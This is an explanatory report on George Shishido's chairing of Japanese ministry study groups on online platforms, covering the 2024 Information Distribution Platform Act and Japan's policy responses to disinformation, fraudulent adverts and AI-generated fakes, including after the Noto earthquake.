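# George Shishido on disinformation, platforms and generative AI

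## Shishido, his study groups and the law on removing unlawful posts

George Shishido (宍戸常寿) is a professor at the University of Tokyo who specialises in constitutional law and information law. He also advises the Japanese government on online platforms, services such as YouTube, X and Facebook where anyone can post and read. He has chaired three expert groups on platforms for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, or MIC), which oversees telecommunications in Japan. The first group's work led to a 2024 law on how large platforms handle requests to remove unlawful posts. The second group wrote a report on false information, the trade in people's attention and generative AI. The third took up legal questions the other two had left open.

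According to 総務省's *「デジタル空間における情報流通の諸課題への対処に関する検討会」（第１回）* (2024), the minutes of the third group's first meeting, Shishido told the other members that his interest in the subject was partly abstract. He wanted to know how public opinion should form in a digital society that still protects free expression, privacy and the secrecy of communications. He saw the flow of information online as the most important practical case of that question.

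### What a study group is, and the three he chaired

An MIC study group is a panel of outside experts that the ministry convenes to advise on policy, and it cannot make law. Ministry staff, acting as its secretariat, prepare the papers, summarise public comments and propose wording, which the members then debate in meetings that outsiders can follow online. The third group has nine members: four law professors, two practising lawyers, a company's head of legal affairs, an economist who studies false information on social media, and the head of an association of consumer advisers. Three bureaus of the Ministry of Justice attend as observers.

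Members choose their chair, although in October 2024 the secretariat proposed Shishido and nobody objected. The chair runs the discussion, names a deputy, and may add members, call in outsiders and set up working groups. This gives him considerable influence over whom the group hears from, but a sentence in one of its reports is weak evidence of his own views.

A study group's report becomes law only if the ministry acts on it, which can happen quickly. 総務省's *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第52回）* (2024), the minutes of the first group's closing meeting on 31 January 2024, records that the members adopted their final report. The head of MIC's telecommunications bureau then told them that the ministry would use it to prepare a bill. Parliament passed the resulting Act that May.

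That first group, the Platform Services Study Group (プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会), began in October 2018 and met 52 times. In his closing remarks, Shishido listed the topics it had covered: applying Japanese telecommunications rules to companies based abroad, services that vouch for identity and authenticity online, false information, defamation, and the handling of users' data. He spoke of having shared in the work throughout, which he counted as five and a half years.

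The Information Flow Study Group (デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会) overlapped with it but was much bigger. It started in November 2023 and reported in September 2024 after 39 meetings. 総務省's *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保に関する検討について* (2024), a ministry overview from November 2024, lists twenty members from fields including cybersecurity, journalism and cognitive science. MIC asked them how generative AI and virtual worlds were changing the circulation of information, which principles should guide a response, and what each party should do.

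The successor group (デジタル空間における情報流通の諸課題への対処に関する検討会) first met on 10 October 2024. Its mandate was to settle the detailed rules under the new Act, work further on the legal measures the Information Flow Study Group had proposed, and look at online advertising. The same overview lists Shishido as chair of both groups.

### From voluntary measures to legal duties

The Platform Services Study Group's final report of February 2020 held that Japan's response to disinformation should begin with voluntary measures by platforms and others in the private sector, rather than legislation. Disinformation対策フォーラム's *Disinformation 対策フォーラム 報告書* (2022) quotes that passage to explain why the forum was created. Platform companies and academics formed the forum in June 2020, with MIC as an observer, and over ten closed meetings they decided to work on fact-checking and media literacy.

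Policy on defamation developed differently. In September 2020 MIC published a package of policies against online abuse, and on that basis the study group began asking platforms to report voluntarily on how they dealt with unlawful and harmful posts. The group's second report, in August 2022, found some improvement on the year before, but outsiders still could not judge from the platforms' answers whether they were removing too much or too little. The group therefore told the government to quickly work out some form of official involvement, such as a code of conduct or a legal framework.

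A working group began studying the removal of unlawful posts in December 2022. It heard from victims, platforms and industry bodies, and it sought public comment on its provisional conclusions twice because free expression was at stake. Its findings became the first part of the study group's last report, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会 第三次とりまとめ* (2024), known as the third report.

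So the move from voluntary measures to legal duties applied to posts that violate somebody's rights. On false information, the third report still relied on voluntary answers to a questionnaire.

The case for legislating rested on how victims get posts removed. MIC's advice centre for unlawful and harmful content took 5,745 enquiries in fiscal 2022, and about two thirds of its enquiries concerned removal. Victims can go to court, usually for a provisional order, but few do because it takes money and time. Asking the platform to apply its own terms of use is cheap and common, but victims often could not find the request form, heard nothing back, or ran into rules written for a global audience with little regard for Japanese law.

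### What a platform must do with a request

MIC's third report sets out a procedure with five parts, from the moment somebody decides to complain about a post.

1. A clear place to apply. The platform shows users where to send a request, accepts it in Japanese, leaves room for the applicant to explain the reasons, and does not make the process a burden in itself.
2. An acknowledgement. The platform confirms that it has received the request and makes the date and time plain, so that the applicant can tell when an answer is due.
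3. Competent staff. The platform employs people who know Japanese culture and society. The report asks only for the minimum necessary, since some had argued that the law should leave staffing to the companies.
4. A time limit. Within about a week the platform tells the applicant whether it has removed the post. It may take longer if it needs to ask the poster for a view, if the case calls for specialist examination, or if it has some other unavoidable reason, but it must say so, and say why, before the week is out.
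5. A decision with reasons. If the platform refuses, it explains the refusal, so that the applicant can tell whether the evidence was too thin or the form wrongly filled in. It need not keep answering the same person's identical request.

The one-week period was based partly on a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents said they would not accept a platform doing nothing for longer than that. The report also cites a 2012 judgment in which the Intellectual Property High Court treated removal within eight days as reasonable in a case about trademark-infringing goods on the shopping site Rakuten.

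These duties apply only to services above a certain size whose purpose is exchange among strangers. The report recommended that regulators measure size in several ways, such as by active users and number of posts, because some services require no registration. Comment functions attached to other kinds of services would usually not be covered. Foreign companies would face the same rules and enforcement as Japanese ones.

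The procedure covers posts that infringe rights, mainly through defamation but also in other ways, such as violating copyright or harming business interests. It excludes posts that break administrative rules, such as rules on selling medicines, on the ground that only the responsible agency can really say whether a breach has occurred. It also excludes merely "harmful" material, because what counts as harmful varies with the reader and the context, and a statute could hardly define it.

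A second set of duties concerns transparency and is broader, covering everything a platform removes for any reason. The platform must publish its removal standards in Japanese, normally give notice before changing them, tell a poster which rule the post broke, and report on how the system is working.

### Why the report orders no removals

The procedure does not require a platform to grant a removal request. Because a platform hosts the post, can delete at scale and earns money from the traffic, the report holds that it has a responsibility to act promptly and properly once it knows, or has good reason to know, that a post is unlawful. But the legal duties the report proposed concern how a platform handles the request, and a platform that refuses within the week and gives its reasons meets them.

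The group considered stronger measures and rejected nearly all of them. It reasoned that if the law punished platforms for leaving unlawful posts up, they would protect themselves by deleting anything doubtful, and the state would be forcing private companies into something close to censorship. It objected to compulsory monitoring on the same grounds. If platforms had to comply automatically with requests from public bodies, posts would be deleted without anybody checking their content. Requiring platforms to suspend repeat offenders' accounts would also block things those users had not yet said. Platforms remain free to take any of these steps under their own terms of use.

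The group was less firm in rejecting a proposal to write a general right of removal into statute. Japanese courts already recognise a right to have a post removed when it violates personal rights such as reputation. Supporters thought that with a statute more victims would use the right and foreign companies would take it more seriously. Opponents expected a provision too vague to help and a large number of careless claims. In a survey, 47.7 per cent of respondents wanted careful discussion first, and the report took the proposal no further. Ryoji Mori, a lawyer on the group, told the closing meeting that he would keep pressing for it. He wanted courts to have criteria suited to social media, since the present ones date from print, and was not seeking more deletion for its own sake. Shishido agreed that this was a large question involving several fields of law, and said that ministries would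 have to work on it together.

### Objections from the press and from business

The group published its draft in December 2023 and received 76 submissions. 総務省's *「プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会第三次とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2024) prints the main comments beside the group's replies.

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会) had opposed legislation on free-expression grounds and pressed for self-regulation. It now accepted the rules as unavoidable because the abuse had become so bad, and told the platforms that their own poor efforts had led to the law. It had little sympathy for them over the one-week limit, saying that examining each case and deciding responsibly is part of the public role of a company that carries information. Its concern was how far the law would reach. It approved of the narrow scope, insisted that fair press criticism is different from abuse, and welcomed the decisions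 not to create removal duties backed by penalties or a statutory right of removal. The group simply recorded this as support.

The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business lobby with many internet companies among its members, was much more critical. It doubted that the draft had shown a need for law on each item, though it did not reject action against defamation. It also kept asking what the wording would require: what makes a contact point "clear and easy to understand", who counts as a person versed in Japanese culture and how many are enough, and how removal standards can be as specific as possible without being too detailed.

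These are fair questions about anything that is to become a legal duty, but the group answered most of them with a stock reply that it would bear the comment in mind. It did add a footnote in response to the association, explaining why the openness duties rest on the same grounds as the procedural ones. When the association warned against extending the rules to other kinds of service, the group took this as agreement with the draft.

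The association disputed the evidence for the time limit. It argued that the survey had asked users, not companies, and that a judgment finding eight days reasonable does not show that nine would be unreasonable. Google also cited a December 2023 Tokyo judgment that a removal 21 days after a court order was not unlawful. One lawyer raised a technical problem. Existing law shields a platform from a poster's claim for damages if the platform asks the poster about the removal and hears no objection for seven days. A one-week limit seems to leave no time for that.

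The group told Google that the deadline was not uniform, since consulting the poster is one of the listed grounds for taking longer, and that within the period platforms only have to send a notice with reasons, not remove the post. This deals with the seven-day problem and partly eases the fear that platforms will delete in haste, but the evidence for the number is still weak.

The association's best point was probably about evaluation. The draft called for outsiders to be able to verify how platforms applied their standards, but did not say who would judge this. If a ministry or its advisory panel graded those standards, the association argued, officials could end up dictating their content, leaving the rules voluntary in name only. The group gave the stock reply here as well, and the final text still does not say who the evaluator should be.

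Others thought the draft was far too weak. Think Kids, a group that campaigns against child abuse, wanted a statutory duty to delete posts and suggested a three-day deadline. X's Japanese subsidiary, by contrast, said a platform should act on defamation only after a court has ruled. Mori replied at the closing meeting that anyone who did not sue would then have to put up with whatever people wrote about them.

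### The Act

Parliament added the new duties to the provider liability law, a 2001 statute that limits when internet companies must pay damages for what users post and lets victims find out who posted it. An official who had been in charge of the law about twenty years earlier recalled that it had only four articles then, compared with dozens now. The revised law is called the Information Distribution Platform Act (情報流通プラットフォーム対処法).

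As described in MIC's minutes, the Act keeps the report's two-part design. Large platforms must handle requests about posts that infringe rights faster, and they must publish their removal standards and report on how they apply them. The Act also creates the role of a specialist who investigates alleged infringements.

MIC asked the successor group to discuss the ministerial ordinances and guidelines that would contain much of the detail: which operators count as large, what they must publish, who qualifies as a specialist, and what makes an application procedure too burdensome. The business lobby had raised several of these questions a few months earlier. MIC also planned a guideline on which kinds of post are unlawful, because people inside and outside parliament had asked for one during the debate on the bill.

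The Act took effect on 1 April 2025. At the end of that month, MIC designated the first five operators under it: Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X.

Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional scholar at Kyoto University who sits on the successor group, had already said at its first meeting that the Act's main limit is that it still works one request at a time, as the old law did. In 2024 scammers flooded social media with fake advertisements using celebrities' names, and they varied and reposted them far faster than the celebrities could file requests. Sogabe thought such problems called for measures aimed at how platforms are built, which the Information Flow Study Group had begun to consider. He also warned that these measures would involve the state more deeply in the platforms' business and so required more caution than the Act did.

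## What the 2024 report found wrong with online information

The new Act deals with posts that violate someone's rights. The Information Flow Study Group studied a wider problem, since a false claim about an earthquake may send a fire crew to the wrong place without defaming anyone. Its report, 総務省's *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), begins by explaining the causes.

### What "soundness" means

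The group's task was to secure the "soundness" (健全性) of information flows. It applied the word to the whole process in which somebody sends information, a service transmits it and somebody receives it, rather than to individual pieces of information or the online space where people speak. It defined the flow as sound when everyone involved plays their expected part at each stage and so puts a set of "basic principles" into effect. Whether the flow is sound therefore can't be judged from a single false post, or from the removal of every false post.

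Some of the principles cover the whole process: free expression and the right to know, a safe and trustworthy digital space, and cooperation among governments, companies, academics and the public. Others apply to a single stage. Senders should be free but responsible, and producers of reliable reporting need the money and staff to continue. Services should carry varied sources fairly, account for how they moderate posts and handle users' data properly. Receivers need to understand how the system works and have real access to it.

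Members had asked early on for a definition of "sound". According to MIC's January 2024 summary of members' opinions, Arisa Ema, who works on the governance of AI, wanted some agreement on what a sound state is and who would secure and check it. Eijiro Mizutani, a legal scholar at Kansai University, also told the group that it had to clarify what the word referred to.

In August 2024 the Japan Association of New Economy, the business lobby that had criticised the earlier report on defamation, complained that the draft still had not done so. It thought the group had covered too many topics to work out any of them properly. It also wanted false information and advertising dealt with separately, and asked why digital space needed special treatment when people also advertise and pass on information offline.

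The final report keeps the passage that the association quoted and follows it directly with the definition. The definition settles what the word refers to, but it gives no test of whether a flow is sound. The principles are broad aims, and the definition does not specify how far a service can fall short of them before the flow counts as unsound. It also leaves open what to do when principles conflict, as free posting and a safe environment often will, although Ema had raised this problem at the first meeting. Flow is also hard to separate from content, because a principle that favours reliable sources needs somebody to decide which sources are reliable. The definition is probably good enough to organise a policy discussion, but it would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

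### False posts, fake adverts and the decline of reliable news

The group sorted the risks into three layers: the problems people encounter online, the underlying technical and commercial structures that produce them, and other factors that speed up the whole process.

The surface layer includes disinformation, which people send to mislead others, and misinformation, which they send without that intention. The group's examples include the claim, spread in 2020, that drinking strong alcohol kills the coronavirus. Nearly 7,000 cases of methanol poisoning followed around the world. Another example is a rumour in Japan the same year that toilet paper would run out, which caused so much panic buying that it did.

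Next come the fake celebrity adverts. The group set these beside police figures for investment fraud through social media:

| Period | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,271 | about ¥27.8 billion |
| January to March 2024 | 1,700 | about ¥21.9 billion |
| April 2024 | 808 | about ¥11.5 billion |

Victims lost more in the first four months of 2024 than in the whole of 2023. These are the report's firmest figures on harm, but they do not measure fake adverts alone, because the police category also includes investment fraud through other kinds of remote contact. Many of the fraudsters did, however, pose as Japanese investors or celebrities.

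The decline of reliable news is slower and harder to measure. Advertisers in Japan spent ¥973.5 billion on social media adverts in 2023, compared with ¥581.4 billion on newspapers, magazines and radio combined. As advertising moves online, news organisations that pay reporters to check facts lose income, and platforms display their work alongside all other content. In a 2023 survey, 52.9 per cent of people who read news online said they did not mind where it came from.

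### How attention becomes money

Most of the structural problems come from how platforms make money. Anyone can post to an unlimited audience for almost nothing, so there is far more material than people can read. Like and repost buttons let readers pass a post on with no effort. A recommendation system then chooses what to show each user based on a record of their past interests, and it picks adverts in much the same way.

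Many platforms make most of their money from advertising, and they earn more when more people see the posts shown with adverts. This gives them a reason to strengthen every feature that helps posts spread. People's attention is scarce because their time is limited, and economists call a market that trades in it an attention economy. The group cited Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, who said the company had realised that with a safer ranking system, people would spend less time on the site and click on fewer adverts.

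Some platforms, such as YouTube and X, pass this incentive on to their users by paying them a share of advertising income that depends partly on views. Users who want that money have to compete for attention, and an alarming made-up story can attract it with less work than a fact that has to be checked. The group mentioned people who filmed themselves making "citizen's arrests" or disrupting election campaigns, and noted that police had arrested some of the posters. It reported the general link between payment and false information only as an opinion that some people hold.

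Platforms can choose to work differently. Hatena, a Japanese company that runs blogs and a service for sharing and commenting on links, told the group's meeting on 27 February 2024 that it avoids ranking posts by raw popularity. It also sorts false posts by motive: organised manipulation, profit, harassment and sincere error. Its community manager found sincere error the hardest to deal with, because deleting such a post can convince its author that there really is a conspiracy. Changing what platforms pay for would do little to stop people who believe what they post.

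Advertisers often do not know what they are funding. About 85 per cent of digital advertising in Japan goes through automated auctions. For each space on a page, software picks a winner among advertisers, then among the services that represent them, and then among the services that sell the space, all in an instant. Neither the advertiser nor the site's owner can easily see which advert will appear where.

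Some operators exploit this by building sites solely for advertising money. According to press reports the group cited, a growing number use generative AI to fill their pages automatically, which makes new pages very cheap to produce. Advertisers pay for worthless views and more junk circulates, though the group gave no figure for how much.

Tracking can also make the harm from fake adverts worse. When someone clicks on one, advertising systems may record this as a sign of interest and show that person similar adverts, so that the people most likely to fall for a fraud see fake adverts most often.

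The group also feared that filter bubbles and echo chambers would push people towards extremes. In a filter bubble, software keeps showing people material like what they clicked on before. In an echo chamber, people gather with others who agree and hear their own opinions repeated. Here too, the group was mostly passing on what others had argued.

*Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) provides some Japanese evidence. The researchers studied posts on X in autumn 2024 about vaccine "shedding", the false idea that vaccinated people give off something harmful to those around them. They linked posts when largely the same users had reposted them. Most posts fell into two big clusters, one rejecting the idea and one promoting it. The two sides passed on different material, but the clusters cannot show whether X's software separated them or they separated themselves.

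The last structural problem is that a few companies, most of them foreign, now dominate. People join the networks that others already use, which helps big services get bigger. The dominant companies write the rules and hold the data, so outsiders struggle to judge whether a company enforces its policies evenly, or whether its recommendations do the damage that critics suspect.

### Generative AI, human judgement and foreign influence

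The group placed generative AI among the accelerating factors. It noted that since 2018 AI had been able to learn from faces, voices and writing to produce convincing fakes. It also cited the World Economic Forum, which in January 2024 ranked false information from AI as the most serious risk of the next two years.

The report's examples date mostly from 2022 and 2023. During a typhoon in September 2022, somebody used AI to make pictures of flooded houses in Shizuoka, and users shared them more than 5,600 times. In a fake video from the same year, President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. In 2023 a video imitated the Japanese prime minister's voice and copied the logo and captions of a television news programme.

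These cases show that people used the tools to deceive, but not how much difference the tools made. The toilet paper rumour spread without AI. So did a 2016 post claiming that a lion had escaped from a zoo after the Kumamoto earthquake, which users reposted more than 20,000 times within an hour. On the evidence of 2024, it was reasonable to treat AI as worsening an existing problem.

The technology has improved a lot since then, and concern has spread from individual fakes to automated campaigns. Shinichi Yamaguchi, an economist who sat on the group, wrote in a July 2026 article for Toyo Keizai Online that foreign interference had begun to look like a real possibility in Japan's 2025 upper house election. He was worried about AI being combined with bots (automated accounts).

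The group already listed foreign influence as a concern in 2024, with Russia's activity around the 2016 American election as the main precedent. But suspicious foreign accounts can have ordinary commercial motives. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined coordinated Chinese-language accounts active in Japanese-language X. Their share of posts in the study's data rose from 5.56 per cent in April 2024 to 22.75 per cent in June, and they mainly posted requests for money, not political claims. The researchers could not explain this surge, but a separate shift in November 2024 coincided with a change in payouts, which fits the group's account of incentives. Even the posts that drew many reactions circulated mostly among the coordinated accounts.

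Human psychology also speeds the spread of false information. People often react quickly and intuitively, and they look for information that confirms what they already believe. Repetition makes a claim feel true but does not help corrections in the same way. According to research presented to the group, a single false statement still influences what people believe after three corrections.

Some evidence suggests that Japanese users have become more suspicious. 日本時事新聞's *地震後の投稿に「本物？」と疑うコメント1.7倍 10年前と比べ 総務省検討会が災害時リテラシー調査* (2026) reports on a ministry survey of 1,800 YouTube comments posted after six earthquakes. The share expressing doubt rose from 3.89 per cent after three earthquakes between 2016 and 2019 to 6.56 per cent after three in 2025 and 2026. The share looking for or sharing further information stayed at 4.11 per cent, and the share assessing or correcting a claim with evidence barely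 changed. The survey covers one platform and used a language model to sort the comments, so it supports only the modest conclusion that more people voice doubt but no more of them go on to check.

### The Noto earthquake

The group also cited a factor that especially affects Japan, its frequent natural disasters. Nomura Research Institute, which studied past disasters for the ministry, found that fear and a shortage of information produce claims that are hard to verify. People then spread these claims, some to help and others to deceive.

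When an earthquake struck the Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024, X had already started paying users according to how many views their posts received. In *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告* (2024), Yuya Shibuya, a member of the group, and her University of Tokyo colleague Nakazato reported preliminary results on the false and misleading information that circulated after the earthquake.

The researchers searched news and fact-checking sites for false claims reported between 1 and 6 January and found 96 posts, or 71 without duplicates, all from X. Two coders labelled each post by its topic, the kind of falsehood and the likely motive. They found that many kinds of post seemed intended to attract views or promote an ideology, though some people who copied rescue requests may have meant well.

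For the second part, Shibuya and Nakazato collected about 2.3 million Japanese-language posts containing the word "earthquake" from the first three days. Among those with keywords linked to false information, they looked for similar wording posted by at least ten accounts. They found 54 patterns of copied text in 3,938 posts, with one pattern accounting for 1,742 of them. Accounts they judged not to belong to Japanese speakers had posted 91.9 per cent of the copies, while Japanese speakers had written 83.2 per cent of posts in the full collection.

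The study does not prove that people abroad copied Japanese text to earn money from views, though that may well have happened. The coders guessed at motives, and a label counted if even one of them chose it. The researchers inferred each user's language from profile text and had no record of what any account earned. They also had no comparable data from before X began paying users. Foreign accounts did most of the copying, but only 55.1 per cent of the posts most likely to be the originals came from non-Japanese speakers. For posts mentioning an "artificial earthquake", the local nuclear plant or gangs of thieves, that share was between 19.5 and 24 per cent.

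Copied text is not always false. Some of it expressed sympathy, and a copied plea for rescue may have been first written by someone who was trapped. The 3,938 posts make up less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, although the search covered only certain keywords and missed anything deleted before 23 January.

Figures on calls for rescue give a better idea of the practical damage. 総務省's *令和6年能登半島地震におけるインターネット上の偽・誤情報の流通・拡散の状況* reports that the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology counted 1,091 such calls on X in the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake, compared with 573 after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake. A January 2026 notice from Fukui Prefecture gives the institute's estimate that 104 of the Noto calls were false, compared with one in Kumamoto. Payment for views is an obvious possible reason for the increase, but much else about X and its users had changed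 in those eight years.

Some false calls for help wasted rescuers' time. Police found no damage at one address, and firefighters found an empty warehouse at another. According to a July 2026 ministry paper, police arrested a man over a fake rescue request in the July after the earthquake. The paper also says that claims of an "artificial earthquake" spread again after a tremor off north-eastern Japan in April 2026, though a news report it cites found fewer such posts than before.

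### How much harm false information does

Right after listing examples, the group cautioned that there was a shortage of objective evidence about how much false information affects society, and that ways to measure this were needed. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the effects were becoming more serious and called for a strong sense of crisis. The group had good evidence that false information exists and sometimes hurts people, but much less evidence about its overall scale or whether the problem was getting worse.

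The gap between claimed harm and evidence is widest for democracy. The group cited an experiment in which false political stories reduced support for a politician or party, mostly among people whose support was already weak. The experiment shows an effect on opinions, but not that false stories change election results. The Japan Association of New Economy pointed out that the draft invoked democracy as a principle but gave few examples from Japanese politics.

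Limited access to data is part of the difficulty. Shibuya and Nakazato noted that X publishes the notes users write to correct misleading posts, but not the posts themselves or how many people saw them. Researchers have to pay for that information, and without it they cannot easily tell how many people a false claim reached.

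## The measures proposed and what became of them

The Information Flow Study Group proposed remedies without waiting for better evidence. In its 2024 report, published by 総務省, it favoured new duties for large platforms and advertising companies, some of them legal, along with education, fact-checking and research. Most of the proposals set a general direction and leave the details to the government. The group did not settle whether regulators would enforce them through orders, fines, surcharges or civil claims.

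### Why the group stopped relying on voluntary action

The large platforms already had rules against false information. TikTok banned false reports that could cause panic in an emergency, and LINE's open chat service gave the "artificial earthquake" rumour as an example of what users must not spread. The group complained that outsiders could not tell how far the companies applied such rules in Japan. When it questioned the companies at hearings, the foreign ones in particular gave no clear account of what they did in Japan.

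Self-regulation had also stalled. SMAJ (ソーシャルメディア利用環境整備機構), an industry body for social media, began drafting codes of conduct on defamation and false information in 2022. In March 2024 it said it had gone back to the start and suspended the work. It thought the government's bill would achieve much of what the defamation code was meant to do. Its members would discuss what to do about false information in light of the study group's debates and new problems such as AI.

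The group concluded that it could not rely on voluntary efforts alone. The suspended code is weaker evidence for this than the hearings, because the companies were partly waiting for the group, which then held the delay against them. Still, two years of drafting had produced no code. In the EU, where the law encourages companies to join such codes, 43 organisations had signed the 2022 code on disinformation.

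### Which false posts, and what to do about them

The group thought a platform should consider acting on a post if it contains a verifiable error and the action is proportionate. Whether it is proportionate depends on how unlawful or harmful the post is, how seriously it could affect society, and how easy the error is to show. The error can also be about who is speaking, as with a fake account.

The report defines disinformation and misinformation separately but applies the same remedies to both, because a platform can rarely tell whether a poster is lying or mistaken. The group suggested exempting parody and satire, and perhaps errors by news organisations. It postponed the question of true statements that mislead through their context.

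It then compared content moderation tools by how much they hide, and therefore how much they restrict expression. A platform can warn the poster, stop the post earning money or mark the account as unverified without hiding the post. A fact-check label or a lower ranking makes the post somewhat less visible. Deletion removes it, and suspending the account also blocks the person's future posts, which is close to prior restraint.

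The measure also has to suit the poster's motive, so the group saw stopping income as a remedy mainly for people who post for money. Promoting reliable sources doesn't require hiding anything, but the group put off deciding which sources count as reliable.

Its proposals for speeding up moderation depend on what is wrong with the post:

| False post | Who could ask the platform to act | Proposed response |
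|---|---|---|
| Violates somebody's rights | The victim | A decision within a set period, as under the 2024 Act |
| Breaks an administrative rule | The agency responsible for that rule | A decision within a set period, with safeguards against misuse by officials |
| Lawful but seriously harmful | Possibly an advertiser whose advert appears beside it, a fact-checker or an agency | Mainly stopping income or adding a label |

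Shishido's first group had excluded posts that break administrative rules from its procedure. The Information Flow Study Group proposed letting the responsible agency ask platforms to remove them. Since this would give officials a way to press for removals, the group said that the agency must publish its procedure and a record of its requests, and that the platform must tell the poster which agency had asked. A platform that complied would not have to compensate the poster.

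The group did not endorse penalties for platforms that fail to delete false posts or suspend accounts, saying they needed further careful study. It was more open to measures against patterns of behaviour, suggesting that platforms might impose gradually heavier measures on people who repeatedly post plainly unlawful falsehoods. Platforms might also limit accounts that copy other people's posts at high frequency, as many accounts did after the Noto earthquake. They could enforce a rule against mass copying without judging what is true, although it would also affect people who copy a sincere plea for help. The group doubted the value of compulsory identity checks, which deter false posts only indirectly and restrict anonymous speech.

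### Risk assessments, disasters and a council

For lawful but harmful material, the group relied mainly on requiring large platforms to examine their own services. Platforms would have this duty because of their size, even if nobody had complained about a post.

The government would set the framework. Companies, academics, civil society and officials would then agree on guidelines about which risks to examine and which kinds of remedies to consider. Each platform would forecast how its algorithms, terms of use and business model affect society, make changes, such as to its recommendations, and report them. The same mix of outside groups would check the results. Where free expression was involved, the non-government members would take the lead, and the government would step in only if the process failed.

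The outsiders cannot check much without information, so the group wanted the law to guarantee them relevant data, including on posts and algorithms, while protecting personal and confidential material. This was probably the most important part of the scheme, because without it platforms would be assessing themselves.

Platforms would also prepare for disasters. Their plans might include promoting reliable sources, special rules for stopping income, enough staff to apply those rules, and faster public reporting than usual. A platform could misuse emergency rules if it alone decided when an emergency began, so the group wanted the same range of outsiders to settle the start and end conditions beforehand.

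These measures needed a standing council, which the group thought legislation might establish. The council would write guidelines, review the platforms' assessments and ask its members for information, and members would be expected to act on what the council agreed. It might also ask platforms to moderate content and later examine whether they had moderated too much or too little. The group admitted that Japan has few organisations able to represent ordinary users on the council.

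### Adverts

The group was more willing to use compulsion on adverts. It noted the view that the law may restrict commercial advertising more broadly than other speech, because advertisers are less easily deterred from speaking and consumers lose money.

The duties would fall on large platforms and advertising intermediaries that take adverts directly from advertisers. Before publication, they would have to check advertisers' identity, publish their screening standards and employ people who understand Japanese and Japanese law. Software does much of the screening, so they might also have to publish its error rate. After publication, they would have to respond quickly to requests from victims and agencies. The group supported measures to guarantee the removal of unlawful adverts, though it had not done so for ordinary posts.

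Legitimate advertisers have a different problem, since their money can end up funding junk sites. The group proposed guidance on lists of sites to avoid or prefer, closed markets with selected publishers, and tools that check where adverts appear. It aimed the guidance at executives, because the staff who buy adverts tend to look only at the price. Intermediaries would vet the sites they pay and say how they deal with pages built solely for advertising income.

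The successor group's output on advertising includes a guideline for monitoring platforms and guidance for advertisers. Separately, in July 2026, 総務省 proposed adding investment adverts that impersonate someone to the examples of unlawful information in its guideline under the Information Distribution Platform Act. Such adverts may fall under a Penal Code amendment, in force since June 2025, that bans the use of certain forged electronic documents. 総務省's *「特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律第26条に関するガイドライン」（改定案）に対する意見募集結果* (2026) records 22 submissions, 21 of them from individuals. The other came from the Japan Interactive Advertising Association, which asked to take part from the drafting stage in future so that the rules fit how online advertising works.

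Suing the platform is an uncertain remedy. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Yusaku Maezawa lost a case against Meta for carrying fraudulent adverts that impersonated him. According to 日本ファクトチェックセンター's *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない* (2026), the court found that Meta had only provided the platform, and also considered that the company screens adverts and removes some.

The 2024 report had cited a 1989 Supreme Court judgment that a newspaper must check an advert if it has special reason to doubt the advert and can foresee that readers will suffer losses. The group drew on this judgment when it wrote that platforms owe reasonable care over the adverts they carry. Maezawa's defeat suggests that victims cannot count on the courts to hold a platform liable on such grounds, at least if the platform has a working screening system.

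### AI-generated content

The group asked platforms to treat false information made with AI much like any other false information, using the same moderation and risk assessments. Experts had also suggested that AI tools could label their output when they generate it, and that platforms could detect AI-made material and label it when they transmit it. The group reported these as ideas that some considered effective, and deferred the question of possible legal duties until the technology and the international debate had developed further.

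The group asked AI companies to recognise that false or biased output can destabilise society, and to take the necessary measures. It also asked them to follow the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries had issued in April 2024, and to set up their own internal controls. All of this was voluntary. The group specified no test, deadline or reporting duty, so it asked much less of AI companies than of platforms.

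Its plans for research were more concrete. The National Institute of Informatics had developed SYNTHETIQ VISION to detect fakes, and the company NABLAS had software that looks for signs of AI in images, video, sound and text. Originator Profile, developed by a Japanese research association, attaches information about the publisher to news articles and adverts to prove where they came from. A project at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology used generative AI to argue against false claims.

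In April 2024 MIC invited bids to develop technology for detection and proof of origin, intended for fact-checkers examining suspicious images, platforms looking for material that breaks their rules, and readers checking who is behind a page or advert. The group wanted fact-checkers to be able to afford the detection tools after the ministry's project ended. It also wanted a common standard for proof of origin built into the main web browsers, since readers will not learn a separate system for every publisher.

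Neither kind of technology establishes whether a claim is true. An AI detector will not flag old flood footage presented as new, because no AI made it. Proof of origin confirms who published an article, but the publisher may still be wrong.

### Education and fact-checking

The remaining measures are voluntary. The group wanted MIC to test "prebunking", or warning people about common tricks before they meet a false claim. Games and quizzes seem to work better and for longer than short texts or videos, but most of the studies come from Europe and America, and nobody knew how well the results would apply in Japan. Once a false claim has spread, fact-checkers are responsible for correcting it.

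Japanese news outlets and specialist organisations published about 260 fact-checks in 2023, up from about 60 in 2019. Around half of Japanese survey respondents had heard of fact-checking, compared with 80 to 90 per cent in South Korea, the United States, Australia and Britain. The specialist organisations depend heavily on money from platforms. The group wanted them to have steadier funding and remain independent of the government, but it did not explain who would pay.

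### What the successor group has taken up

The successor group has separated rules on content from rules on the design of services. It relies in part on codes of conduct, returning to a method that had produced nothing by 2024.

It is also still discussing how much platforms should do before anyone complains. In October 2026 it sent written questions about disasters, the handling of disputes and posts that violate rights to the first five operators designated under the Act. *名誉毀損の削除、SNS大手5社の答えに差* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that all five said they remove or restrict insults that break their own rules, but found defamation hard to judge. If a disputed post does not break its rules, X generally waits for a court order or similar legal process. LINE Yahoo also removes posts that may violate someone's rights. It said that judges find these cases difficult too, noting that courts had ordered removal in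 nine of 32 claims across five of its services.

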